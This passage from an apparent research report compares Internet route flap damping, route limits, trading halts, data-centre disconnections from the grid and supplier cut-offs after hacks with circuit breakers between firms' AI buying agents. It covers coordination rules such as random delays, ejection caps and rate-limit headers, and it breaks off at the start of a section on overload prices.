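The simulation had 100 routers in a grid. One link at the edge failed and recovered a minute later. The router next to it didn't suppress the route, which was correct for a single failure. But the failure and recovery set off several hundred messages across the network, which led routers elsewhere to suppress the route on about 275 links. The messages stopped after two minutes and didn't resume until the 26th minute, when the first routers began to restore the route. Their announcements set off new rounds of suppression, and the network didn't settle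 until the 86th minute.

One router, seven steps from the fault, would have restored the route after about 33 minutes, but later announcements from its neighbours kept raising its score for the route, so it waited more than 83 minutes. The first burst of messages raised the score only to about 3,000, which is enough to suppress the route for half an hour. A single burst would have to raise the score to 12,000 to suppress the route for an hour, and Zhang and colleagues never saw a score close to that. Repeated delays therefore explain the long outages better than one very high score does.

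Damping contained the fault when a link kept failing, but it greatly prolonged the effects of a brief failure. After five failures, the router next to the link had the highest score and suppressed the route for longest. By the time it restored the route, all the other routers' timers had run out, so its announcement couldn't prolong any of them. The total delay then matched what the designers had intended.

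In these simulations, every router used damping and would pass on any route. Real networks often refuse to carry traffic between two of their providers, which leaves fewer false paths to explore. When Zhang and colleagues added this rule to a simulation of 208 networks, far fewer routers suppressed the route by mistake, and the delays came closer to the intended ones. The few routers that still suppressed it by mistake had long delays.

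Mao and colleagues proposed that each announcement include the sender's preference for the route, so that the receiver could recognise a neighbour working down its list of alternatives. Zhang and colleagues proposed that each message name the link whose failure had caused it, so that a router would count each failure only once. In simulations, both fixes removed the false suppression, and the second also stopped the timers from delaying each other. But both required networks to send each other extra information, and router makers adopted neither.

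### Why operators switched it off

Different default settings had already caused faults that were hard to diagnose, because networks treated the same unstable route differently. Cisco suppressed a route at 2,000 points, while its competitor Juniper did so at 3,000 but also added 1,000 points when a route came back. RIPE, a forum for European network operators, published common settings so that networks would treat unstable routes the same way. The 2001 version advised against suppressing any route before its fourth change. That wouldn't have protected the route in the five-network example, where one failure produced four changes.

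By 2006 routers had become powerful enough to handle most of the extra messages. RIPE concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease" and recommended against damping. Most operators switched it off, according to *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, a 2011 paper by Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues that argued for bringing it back.

### Changing one number

Pelsser and colleagues kept damping's design and looked for a better threshold. For a week in 2010, they connected a Cisco router to a large Internet exchange and a global provider. They had modified the router's software to calculate every penalty score but never suppress a route, so they could work out what effect any threshold would have had.

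About 3% of the address blocks accounted for 36% of the messages. Most of the others that passed 2,000 points did so only briefly. Of 64 blocks that stayed above 12,000 points for at least six hours, 53 also passed 18,000. A much higher threshold would therefore still catch the worst blocks and spare most of the others.

Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, turned the findings into an Internet standard, which includes these estimates:

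| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed during the week | Share of all blocks | Reduction in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco's default) | 43,342 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 11,253 | 3.4% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 18,000 | 311 | 0.1% | 8% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spares 90% of the blocks the router would otherwise suppress, and still achieves 40% of the reduction in messages. The standard recommends at least 6,000 for operators who want fairly aggressive damping and at least 12,000 for cautious ones. The 2011 paper put the cautious setting first. Neither setting would stop a fault quickly. Even at 6,000, a router would suppress the route of the link that failed every two minutes only after nine failures over 16 minutes.

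The estimates come from one router that never suppressed any routes, so they can't show what effect many such routers would have on each other. A higher threshold should reduce the problem with the timers because fewer routers would suppress a route, but the measurements didn't test this. Pelsser and colleagues left the effect in complex networks for later work.

The standard also mentions a known attack in which someone fakes instability so that other networks suppress a victim's routes. Higher thresholds make this slightly harder.

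### Old defaults that stayed in use

Under the 2014 standard, router makers were to keep their old defaults, because changing them could disrupt networks that relied on them. So an operator who switched damping on without reading the advice would still get a threshold of 2,000 or 3,000.

Gray and colleagues made the first large measurement of how many networks use damping. From seven sites around the world, they repeatedly announced and withdrew test routes for two hours, then stopped. On a path without damping, the final announcement arrived within about a minute. On a path with damping, the route disappeared during the burst of changes and often came back tens of minutes after the burst ended. They compared many overlapping paths to estimate which networks were using damping.

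At least 9.1% of the measured networks used damping. The true share is probably higher, because the test couldn't detect networks that damp only their own customers. Gray and colleagues estimated, partly from the replies of almost 50 operators, that about 60% of the networks with damping used the outdated defaults. This was six years after the standard and 14 years after RIPE had advised operators to turn damping off.

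Some networks had chosen more carefully which neighbours' routes to damp. Verizon, one of the largest American carriers, damped routes from all its measured neighbours except one. An operator may exempt a neighbour that provides the only connection to some part of the Internet, since a false trip would leave no alternative route. A retailer could make the same exception for its only supplier of a product, if it also had an exposure cap.

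Operators still disagree about how common damping is. On a mailing list for North American operators, ytti (2026) wrote in March that "almost no one uses dampening", even though some routes change thousands of times a day. randy (2026) replied with the 9% figure from Gray and colleagues. ytti also suggested that a milder kind of damping might be useful, in which a router ranks an unstable route lower but doesn't discard it. This would have solved X's problem in the five-network example, because X would have kept using its only route however low it ranked. A buying agent could similarly move a doubtful supplier to the bottom of its list and still order from it when nobody else had stock.

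### The Verizon leak of 2019

Networks also limit how many routes they accept from each neighbour. If a neighbour announces more than the limit, the router closes the whole connection. This protects against route leaks, in which a neighbour suddenly announces routes it shouldn't, such as routes to other companies' addresses.

On 24 June 2019, one such leak disrupted much of the Internet. DQE Communications, an Internet provider in Pennsylvania, used software that split large address blocks into smaller ones to steer its own traffic. Routes to these smaller blocks were dangerous outside DQE's network, because routers prefer a route to a smaller block over a route to the large block that contains it. DQE announced the routes to a customer, the metals company Allegheny Technologies, which passed them on to its other provider, Verizon. Verizon then announced them to the rest of the Internet.

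Traffic for Amazon, Cloudflare and many others then headed for Allegheny's connection, which couldn't carry it. Levy's *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (2019) dates the leak from 10:34 to 12:38 UTC and cites a count of about 2,400 affected networks. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* reports that the company, which delivers web traffic for other companies, lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point.

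Cloudflare argued that a limit on the number of routes Verizon accepted from Allegheny would have prevented the leak. Cloudflare was harmed by the leak and wrote its account the same day, without a reply from Verizon, but the routing data support its argument. Levy found only one route registered to Allegheny in the public registry, while at least 101 routes to Cloudflare's addresses alone leaked through Allegheny, so even a loose limit would probably have tripped.

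Three large networks (AT&T, NTT and Telia) protected themselves with a different local rule. The largest networks all connect directly to each other, so none should need a third to reach another. If one of them announces a route that passes through another, something has gone wrong. The three rejected all such routes, and Cloudflare's traffic with AT&T showed no disturbance. AT&T also rejected routes that contradicted signed records of who owned which addresses.

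Other large networks, including Sprint, Vodafone and Telecom Italia, accepted the leaked routes. Telecom Italia had a direct connection to Cloudflare but still lost traffic, because its routers preferred the leaked routes, which were more specific. Filters at three other networks protected those networks and anyone who relied on them, but couldn't stop Verizon from sending the routes elsewhere. The leak ended after Cloudflare's engineers reached DQE by phone and DQE stopped announcing the routes to Allegheny.

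### A correct trip that looked like a mistake

Three years later, Cloudflare itself leaked routes, and a limit at its provider stopped the leak. *BGP security and confirmation biases* (2022) describes how Cloudflare engineers moved a connection in Newark to a faster link. While they tested the link, temporary filters blocked all routes in both directions. An engineer then removed these filters, but the plan had left out the permanent filters that should have replaced them, so Cloudflare's router began to announce every route it had. The provider's router hit its limit and closed the connection.

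The limit was 40 routes lower than the number Cloudflare was announcing at that site, so the engineers thought the provider had set it too low and didn't look for a fault. They asked for a higher limit, and the provider approved it. The connection came back at 12:08 and immediately tripped the limit again. An engineer then checked what the router was sending, and the team had fixed the error by 12:14.

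The two leaks lasted 32 seconds and seven seconds and involved up to 2,000 routes. Cloudflare saw no effect on its own customers, though it said other networks might have been affected. The 2019 leak had lasted two hours. The incidents differed in other ways, but the limit kept the Newark leak short.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on people to reset breakers. Competent engineers on both sides blamed a limit that was too low. They were right about the limit, but that didn't rule out a second cause. The provider avoided a longer leak because it raised the limit instead of removing it. Likewise, if a retailer's orders trip a supplier's limit, the supplier's staff should inspect the orders before raising the limit, even if the retailer has a good explanation.

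Cloudflare responded by making its routers reject all routes on a connection until somebody configures a filter. Operators still have to judge where to set a limit on routes. In *BGP OPSEC*, a draft of new security guidance, Fiebig and Hilliard (2026) advise them to weigh what they lose when a limit closes a connection, and to choose limits that won't cause outages in normal operation. A false trip does more harm with a route limit than with damping, because the limit cuts off everything a neighbour offers, while damping suppresses one route at a time.

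### How far the comparison with agents holds

Firms with agents are in a similar position to these networks. Each network chose its own settings and couldn't see its neighbours'. Advice from RIPE and the 2014 standard was voluntary, and outdated defaults stayed in use for years. Firms that install breakers with a library's default settings may well be just as slow to change them.

Damping tripped falsely because routers counted messages instead of faults. Breakers between agents could trip falsely for a similar reason. Suppose a supplier's carrier cancels a delivery. The supplier's agent tries three other carriers, sends the retailer a new delivery date each time, and then cancels the order. If the retailer's breaker counts every change as a failure, it would record four. The retailer can avoid this by counting each order only once, because the messages all carry the same order number. But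 if one carrier's breakdown delays thirty orders, the retailer would still count thirty failures, and it couldn't tell that they had a single cause.

The damping timers have a weaker parallel in circuit breakers. An ordinary open breaker sends no orders, so most messages from the counterparty can't prolong the wait. But a failed test can, and a retailer's test will fail if the supplier's breaker against the carrier is still open. Suppose a shopping agent, a retailer and a supplier each have an open breaker against the next firm in the chain, and each breaker tests once a minute. After the carrier recovers, the supplier may take a minute to find out, the retailer another minute, and the shopping agent a third. If repeated failures have lengthened each open time to 16 minutes, the wait could reach 48 minutes. As with damping, the firms furthest from the fault would be the last to recover.

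The damping studies give little evidence on whether orders will overload the remaining suppliers, because they measured whether a route was available and didn't model the traffic that moved to other routes. Traffic did overwhelm a small network in the 2019 leak, but a false announcement, not a breaker, had drawn it there.

Networks also have better information than firms with agents would. A route announcement lists every network on the path, and AT&T, NTT and Telia needed that list to recognise the leak. A retailer can't see past its supplier, so it couldn't apply such a rule.

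The harm done by waiting differs too. An unstable route mostly wastes processing time, which modern routers can spare, so it makes sense to wait for nine failures before suppressing it. A high threshold would also suit a supplier's agent that is sometimes slow, but not one that ships the wrong goods, because the retailer could have nine wrong deliveries to return before its breaker opened.

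## What happened when traders, data centres and customers of hacked suppliers disconnected on their own rules?

Trading firms, data centres and hospitals have also cut off counterparties under their own rules. Each time, the harm came partly from the original fault and partly from the disconnections, in proportions that varied widely. One power fault would have gone almost unnoticed if nobody had disconnected, whereas a ransomware attack did most of its damage regardless of what customers did.

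### Trading firms on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. That September, the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly reported finding two separate shortages of buyers, one in a futures contract and one in individual shares.

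The futures contract was the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 the standing offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

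At 2:45:28 the exchange's own breaker tripped and paused trading for five seconds. The breaker trips when the next trades could set off a chain of automatic sell orders at much lower prices. According to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. Buyers returned, and the price started to climb as soon as trading resumed. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the contract reached its low in the same second that the pause began.

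Individual shares kept falling, largely because of private breakers. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices passed a preset threshold, so that staff could check conditions before trading again. Staff had to consider that the price data might be wrong, that the exchanges might later cancel the trades, and that the firm might exceed its own risk limits. Some firms resumed but set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could follow only a few shares.

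With so few real bids left, some sell orders were filled at stub quotes. These are placeholder bids, some as low as a cent, that dealers post to meet their duty to quote a price without intending to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 values. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

A local breaker at the New York Stock Exchange may have made things worse. When a share moved too fast, the exchange switched it from automatic trading to a slower mode. By CME Group's account, it did this to Procter & Gamble's shares at 2:45:52. Orders then went to other venues, which had fewer buyers and didn't necessarily follow the same rule. The share price fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15, more than a third below its level that morning. CME Group had an interest in showing that the trouble lay outside its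 own market, but its account illustrates how a breaker on one exchange can send trading to weaker ones.

The timing helps to separate the two kinds of harm. IFM reports that adjusted trading volume in the E-mini was eight times that of a large fund tracking the same index, which convinced most traders that the futures were leading share prices. If so, shares should have risen when the futures recovered, but Procter & Gamble kept falling for another 107 seconds. The investor's program can explain a fall of several percent across the market, but shares could trade at a cent only if buyers were absent. Trades at such extreme prices were a small part of the total, since over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The regulators didn't estimate how far shares would have fallen if every firm had kept trading. A firm that kept buying on faulty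 data could also have lost a great deal.

Withdrawal explains much less of the fall in the futures. *The Flash Crash*, a set of research slides based on detailed trading records, finds that high-frequency traders in the E-mini behaved much as they had on the previous three days. It attributes the fall to a brief excess of long-term sellers over long-term buyers. Other traders bought the surplus contracts, but only at a much lower price. There may also have been manipulation. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with 22 criminal counts, which according to Encyclopedia.pub included using software to place deceptive orders just before the crash.

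After the crash, US exchanges introduced pauses that stop trading in a single share on every venue at once, which removes the incentive to send orders elsewhere. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, found that these pauses tend to break short-lived price trends and help the market find a price. Traders also behaved differently just because a pause was possible. But the pauses didn't calm the market afterwards, and many pauses at once can cause problems. SEC staff counted more than 1,200 halts on 24 August 2015, when there was heavy selling in the morning. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and the prices of many such funds diverged from the value of their holdings. Dealers can't easily price a basket when trading in some of its shares has stopped.

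### Three dips in a minute

On 10 July 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, disconnected from the power grid in northern Virginia. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid, found that the data centres' own protection systems disconnected all of them, and that utility equipment disconnected none.

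The trouble began when a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. The breakers correctly disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many power line faults clear by themselves, so the breakers then closed again automatically to test the line, much as a half-open software breaker sends a test call. Because this fault was permanent, each test caused another short circuit, and the voltage nearby dropped to 25–40% of normal.

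| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Length in milliseconds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | End A reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | End B reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | End A reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | End B reconnects |

A data centre can bridge a dip this short with batteries. But many also counted the dips, and typically treated three within one minute as a sign that the grid was unreliable. The data centre then switched to its backup supply and stayed there until a person reconnected it. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this rule "3 strikes you're out". At the third dip, about 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts disconnected together.

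One broken part had therefore produced six dips, just as one lost link could produce four route changes under damping. The voltage was low for only 341 milliseconds in total. NERC's timings show how much depended on the exact numbers in the rule. A rule that needed five dips in a minute would not have tripped, because no minute contained more than four. A rule that needed three within 15 seconds would not have tripped either, because the third came 15.9 seconds after the first.

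The drop in demand raised the grid's frequency from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047, and it took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. NERC judged that neither change posed a reliability risk that day. Operators had long planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, but they hadn't anticipated losing customers on this scale.

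The disconnections caused almost all of this disturbance. If the data centres had stayed connected, the grid would have lost only one line, which its protection had already isolated correctly. NERC doesn't model that outcome, but the disturbance would almost certainly have been smaller.

Reconnection depended on each building's equipment. Ordinary battery systems return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Rotary systems, in which a flywheel carries the load while a diesel engine starts, typically need someone to switch them back by hand. Any data centre that has tripped on the counting rule also needs to be switched back by hand, and the 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours. Its return caused no significant problems, but NERC warns that a large block of demand returning uncontrolled could disturb the grid again. It recommends that operators agree in advance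 on how fast big customers may reconnect.

### The second wave of July 2026

The same area had another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* calls the 2026 event the largest of its kind that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. A cable on a line owned by the utility Dominion had pulled free from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts let the fitting overheat. The line's protection again worked correctly.

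This time the data centres left in two waves. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's findings alongside Dominion's preliminary timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, then fails its first test |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts leave |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The two ends of the line fail their last tests and stay open |
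| 07:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts leave |

PJM and Dominion attribute the second wave of disconnections to the first. The loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage, and other data centres disconnected in response. If they are right, about a quarter of the lost load tripped because other customers had tripped. This is the clearest real example here of breakers setting off other breakers, but it isn't conclusive. The line's last failed tests came only 10 and 15 seconds before the second wave, and some data centres may also have been counting the voltage dips from those tests.

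The waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but total demand fell by only about 3,800, perhaps because some load had already returned. Automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and PJM told power stations to produce less. Supply and demand were back within the permitted limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour, much faster than in 2024. A market of agents would have no operator to absorb the first wave before it caused a third wave.

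Engineers disagree about what the data centres did wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said they were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the fault in 2024 was a lack of coordination, not any individual setting, because the counting rule ignored how power lines test themselves. Companies had also copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the buildings tripped together.

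Savalia's explanation fits the 2024 timings better, though both men may be right about different buildings. He also explains that owners chose cautious settings because moving to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers is very expensive. Owners therefore have a strong incentive to trip early, even though the consequences fall on the grid. PJM proposed new requirements for large computing sites that September, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

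### Change Healthcare

In both power events, the line's protection isolated the fault within a fraction of a second, but a hacked supplier may stay dangerous for weeks. Change Healthcare, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, carries insurance claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. On 21 February 2024 a ransomware group encrypted much of its system.

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the company had immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres because it didn't know how the attackers had got in. The day after the cut-off, the American Hospital Association advised hospitals that might be exposed to consider disconnecting from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes Change, until there was independent confirmation that it was safe to reconnect. Service may therefore have been lost for three reasons: the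 encryption, UnitedHealth's cut-off and the customers' own disconnections.

The combined harm was large. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals between 9 and 12 March. Of these, 94% reported a financial effect and 74% an effect on patient care. More than 80% said their cash flow had suffered, and nearly 60% of that group put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. AHA later explained that the effects on patients included delayed authorisations for necessary treatment.

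In a letter to the Senate, the American Hospital Association cited a $6.3 billion fall in claims submitted by one data firm's clients, which include 1,850 hospitals, during the first three weeks, or $300 million a day. Some of this income was only delayed, since hospitals could submit many of the claims later, but they still had to pay their staff in the meantime. The association was seeking help for hospitals, so it had a reason to stress the damage.

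These figures don't separate the harm done by the attack from the harm done by the disconnections. The letter attributes the harm to Change's loss of function, which is probably right for most of it, because a hospital loses little by cutting its link to a service that has stopped working. But Optum was a much larger business than Change, and Witty testified that there was no evidence the attack had spread beyond Change. Hospitals that followed the advice to disconnect from all of Optum would therefore have given up working services as a precaution. It's impossible to tell from the outcome whether disconnecting stopped the attack from spreading or whether it would have stayed within Change anyway.

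The disconnections came too late to protect the data. According to Witty, the attackers had entered nine days before they encrypted anything. Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, put the number of people whose health information was compromised at 100 million and the cost of the response at $2.4 billion. UnitedHealth later raised the number of people to about 190 million.

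Other companies could process claims, but hospitals couldn't switch to them quickly. Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack* reported a survey in which 67% of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to change claims processors. Most hospitals (81%) said their temporary arrangements had been only somewhat successful, and 11% said they had been unsuccessful.

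Reconnection was slow too. UnitedHealth announced that electronic prescribing was working again on 7 March, 15 days after the attack. It scheduled electronic payments for 15 March and planned to start reconnecting customers to the claims network on 18 March, after 26 days. In the AHA survey, 60% of hospitals said they would need between two weeks and three months to resume normal operations once service was restored. This was partly a forecast, because the survey ended less than three weeks after the attack.

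### Revoking a chat agent's keys

The case closest to firms' agents is Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, connected it to other services so it could record what it learned. Each customer gave Drift an access token, a digital key that let it into the customer's account on Salesforce, a platform for sales records.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The attackers searched the data for passwords and keys that could have let them into other systems. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

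On 20 August, 12 days after the theft began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce. No customer had to detect the theft or agree to the disconnection. This helped because the attackers' requests carried valid keys and received normal replies, so a breaker that counted errors would not have tripped.

The disconnection was also too narrow at first. Google then found that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. On 28 August Salesforce blocked all of Salesloft's products, including Drift. Salesloft took the Drift agent offline on 5 September. Two days later Salesforce restored the other products but kept Drift disconnected.

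Most of the known harm came from the theft of data. The disconnections took a sales tool away from customers, and for ten days also cut Salesforce's connections to Salesloft products that Salesforce later judged safe to reconnect. This probably mattered to sales teams, but it was a small loss compared with a hospital being unable to bill. Without the revocation, the stolen tokens would have kept working until each of several hundred customers noticed and cancelled its own.

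### Spare capacity, shared triggers and the power to reconnect

| Case | Spare capacity elsewhere | What tripped the breakers | Who could reconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, 2010 | Little while traders were absent | The same fall in prices | Each trading firm |
| Virginia, 2024 | Backup supplies on site | The same voltage dips, under similar rules | Mostly the data centres' staff |
| Change, 2024 | Other processors, but slow to join | News of the attack | UnitedHealth and each customer, separately |
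| Drift, 2025 | Other sales tools | Discovery of the theft | The platforms |

Spare capacity protected the firms that owned it. The data centres had their own generators, so they lost nothing by disconnecting, and this made them quicker to do so and disturb everyone else. Rival processors may have had room for hospitals' claims, but that was of little use to a hospital without a working connection to one. A retailer would benefit more from a second supplier with which it already trades a little than from three with which it has never traded.

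Disconnecting on a shared trigger did the most harm when the counterparty was sound. The shares that sold for a cent belonged to healthy companies, and Virginia's grid had already isolated its broken line. In these cases it would have been better if some firms had waited. With Drift, it was better for everyone to disconnect at once because attackers had the tokens. Breakers that respond to delays or price swings should therefore differ somewhat between firms, while those that respond to a confirmed theft should all act immediately.

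Reconnection time depended largely on what somebody had to establish first. The futures exchange only had to wait for new orders, which took five seconds. Data-centre staff had to see a steady voltage, and took between half an hour and several hours. Salesforce needed ten days to decide which of Salesloft's products were safe, and Change's customers wanted outside assurance about systems they couldn't inspect. Restoration times can also vary between similar sites. In a summary of lessons from power losses at cryptocurrency mines, PJM (2026) recommends studying and tracking that variation.

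Firms that use agents will need different plans for short and long delays. A retailer with two weeks of stock can easily wait for an overloaded supplier to recover. But if the supplier has been hacked and takes as long as Change did to start reconnecting its main service, the retailer will have no stock for the last 12 days of the wait.

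## What would firms have to share for their breakers to work together?

After the Virginia disconnections, the grid's operator could propose common rules for data centres. A market of agents has no operator, so its firms would have to find another way to coordinate. They could follow the same local rules without exchanging messages, warn their neighbours when they themselves are in trouble, or let a central body watch the whole market and intervene.

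### The same rules, with no messages

Common local rules require the least of firms, because no firm has to trust another's messages or reveal anything about itself, and each can start using them without permission.

The simplest rule is to wait a random time before each test call, such as the delay of up to a minute that would protect the supplier with 3,000 retailers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends random delays for agents' retries. *Outlier detection (proto)*, the settings page for the Envoy proxy's built-in breaker, includes a random delay for this purpose, but the default is zero seconds.

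Envoy's breaker monitors a group of hosts, which are usually interchangeable copies of one service. By default it ejects a host, or stops sending it requests, after five server errors in a row. The first ejection lasts 30 seconds, the second 60, and so on up to five minutes. Another setting controls the chance that Envoy ejects a host it has flagged. The default for repeated server errors is 100%, and an operator can lower it to introduce ejections gradually.

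Retailers could use the same idea to limit how many orders move at once. Take the three suppliers at 70% of capacity, where the loss of one pushed the other two to 105%. If each retailer leaves with a probability of one half, the other two run at only about 87.5%. With *n* equal suppliers at utilisation *u*, the share of one supplier's business that can move without overloading the others is at most:

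(n − 1) × (1 − u) ÷ u

For three suppliers, this is 86% at 70% utilisation but only 22% at 90%, so a coin toss wouldn't be enough in a busy market. The rule also leaves half the customers with a supplier that may really be faulty, which is tolerable if the supplier is slow but not if it ships the wrong goods.

### Limits on cutting off too many at once

Envoy also caps the share of hosts it will eject, at 10% by default. Under that cap, a retailer with 50 suppliers could cut off at most five. For a retailer with three suppliers, even one exceeds the cap, so it could cut off none unless it raised the cap or turned on a setting that always allows one ejection. With that setting, it could drop one supplier but would have to keep the other two, even if the extra orders slowed them down.

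The cap stops a retailer from cutting off all its suppliers. But because it applies to each retailer separately, all the retailers could still cut off the same supplier.

Envoy's *Panic threshold* describes a second safeguard. If the share of available hosts falls below a threshold, 50% by default, Envoy ignores health records and sends requests either to all hosts or to none. This is meant to stop failures from cascading as load concentrates on the remaining hosts.

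Suppose ten suppliers each receive 60 orders an hour and can fill 100. The retailers have raised their caps, and their breakers cut off six suppliers, so the other four would receive 150 orders each. If the retailers spread their orders over all ten again, each supplier gets 60. If the six trips were false, every order goes through. If the six suppliers are really down, 360 orders fail, but the other four stay within capacity and fill 240. If the retailers instead sent every order to those four, they could fill 400 by refusing the excess cleanly, but far fewer if the overload made them crash. Envoy's documentation suggests sending no requests at all when a service tends to fail completely.

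Backup hosts can delay panic mode. In Envoy's examples, when half the hosts in the main group are available, that group gets 70% of the traffic and a healthy backup group gets the other 30%. Each remaining main host then carries 1.4 times its usual load, so this works only if those hosts normally run below about 71% of capacity.

Neither safeguard should apply to a breaker that opened on proof that a supplier sent the wrong goods or made false charges. Otherwise, a retailer with few suppliers left would start ordering from that supplier again.

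### Staying connected through small disturbances

Grid codes, the technical rules for connecting to a power network, commonly require power stations to stay connected through voltage dips of a stated depth and length. Retailers could adopt a similar rule, such as not cutting off a supplier until it has been slow for two minutes. During the wait, the bulkhead and exposure cap would limit what a retailer has tied up to, say, 20 busy threads and $10,000 of unsettled orders. A brief fault at a carrier would then usually end before anyone disconnected.

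The main objection to all these rules is that the firm that waits takes the loss, while the benefit goes mostly to others. Virginia's data centres disconnected early because they lost almost nothing by switching to batteries. A grid operator can make following the rules a condition of connection, but a supplier can only ask for this in a contract, and a large retailer may refuse.

Identical rules can also cause the trouble they are meant to prevent, as when many data centres disconnected on the third dip. Firms should therefore share the form of a rule but vary the numbers. Adoption may be slow, since most networks that used route damping kept the old thresholds years after engineers had retuned them. Software makers can speed adoption by changing the defaults. According to *Ztunnel outlier detection*, the software company Solo now turns on this kind of breaker by default in its version of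 Istio, a program that manages traffic between services.

### Refusals that give a reason

Local rules can't tell a retailer why a supplier refused an order. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, a draft Internet standard, define three reasons that a server can attach to a refusal. A retailer's breaker could respond differently to each:

| Reason | Meaning | Possible response |
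|---|---|---|
| Quota exceeded | The retailer has sent too many requests | Slow down and record no failure |
| Temporary reduced capacity | The supplier can't serve its normal load | Send fewer orders and record no failure |
| Abnormal usage detected | The retailer's requests look accidental or malicious | Stop the buying agent and have a person inspect it |

Sharing reasons like these would help stop one breaker from tripping the next, which is what happened when the supplier lost its carrier but could still fill orders for collection.

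The draft also lets a server state how many requests a client may still send and for how long. In one example, a client has 60 requests left in the current minute, but the server runs short of resources and offers only 20. An ordinary breaker can only stop all requests, but with these limits a supplier could ask every customer for the 16% cut that ended the overload in Alvaro and colleagues' simulation.

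Polli and colleagues suggest that servers add a random amount to the waiting times they give, so that clients don't all return together. Clients should limit the waiting times they accept, because a faulty reply could specify a wait of a million seconds (more than 11 days). The standard isn't finished. In *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, Pardue judged the previous version technically sound but "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems.

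Google uses a stronger signal inside its own systems. Each request can carry a count of earlier attempts. If an overloaded server receives many repeated requests, the service's other servers are probably overloaded too, so it replies "overloaded; don't retry". Only the service directly above the overloaded one may retry. In the chain from shopper to carrier, this rule would cut the worst case from 64 requests per order to four.

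That works only if every firm passes the instruction on and interprets it the same way. Even within Google, many systems marked urgent requests in incompatible ways before the company standardised the markings.

Agents add a further difficulty because most toolkits for building them don't pass the waiting time to the part that plans the agent's next step, according to tianpan.co's engineering blog post *Load Shedding Was Built for Humans. Agents Amplify the Storm You're Shedding* (2026). The tool waits as instructed, but the agent sees only a failure and tries something similar. The post gives no measurements, but in a market, a supplier's request to wait 30 seconds would lead such an agent to order immediately from another supplier. Some agents may also be slow to return when a supplier announces its recovery, since *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased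 capacity* (2026) reports that agents can leave capacity unused even when they share evidence that it has grown.

### Overload prices that travel upstream

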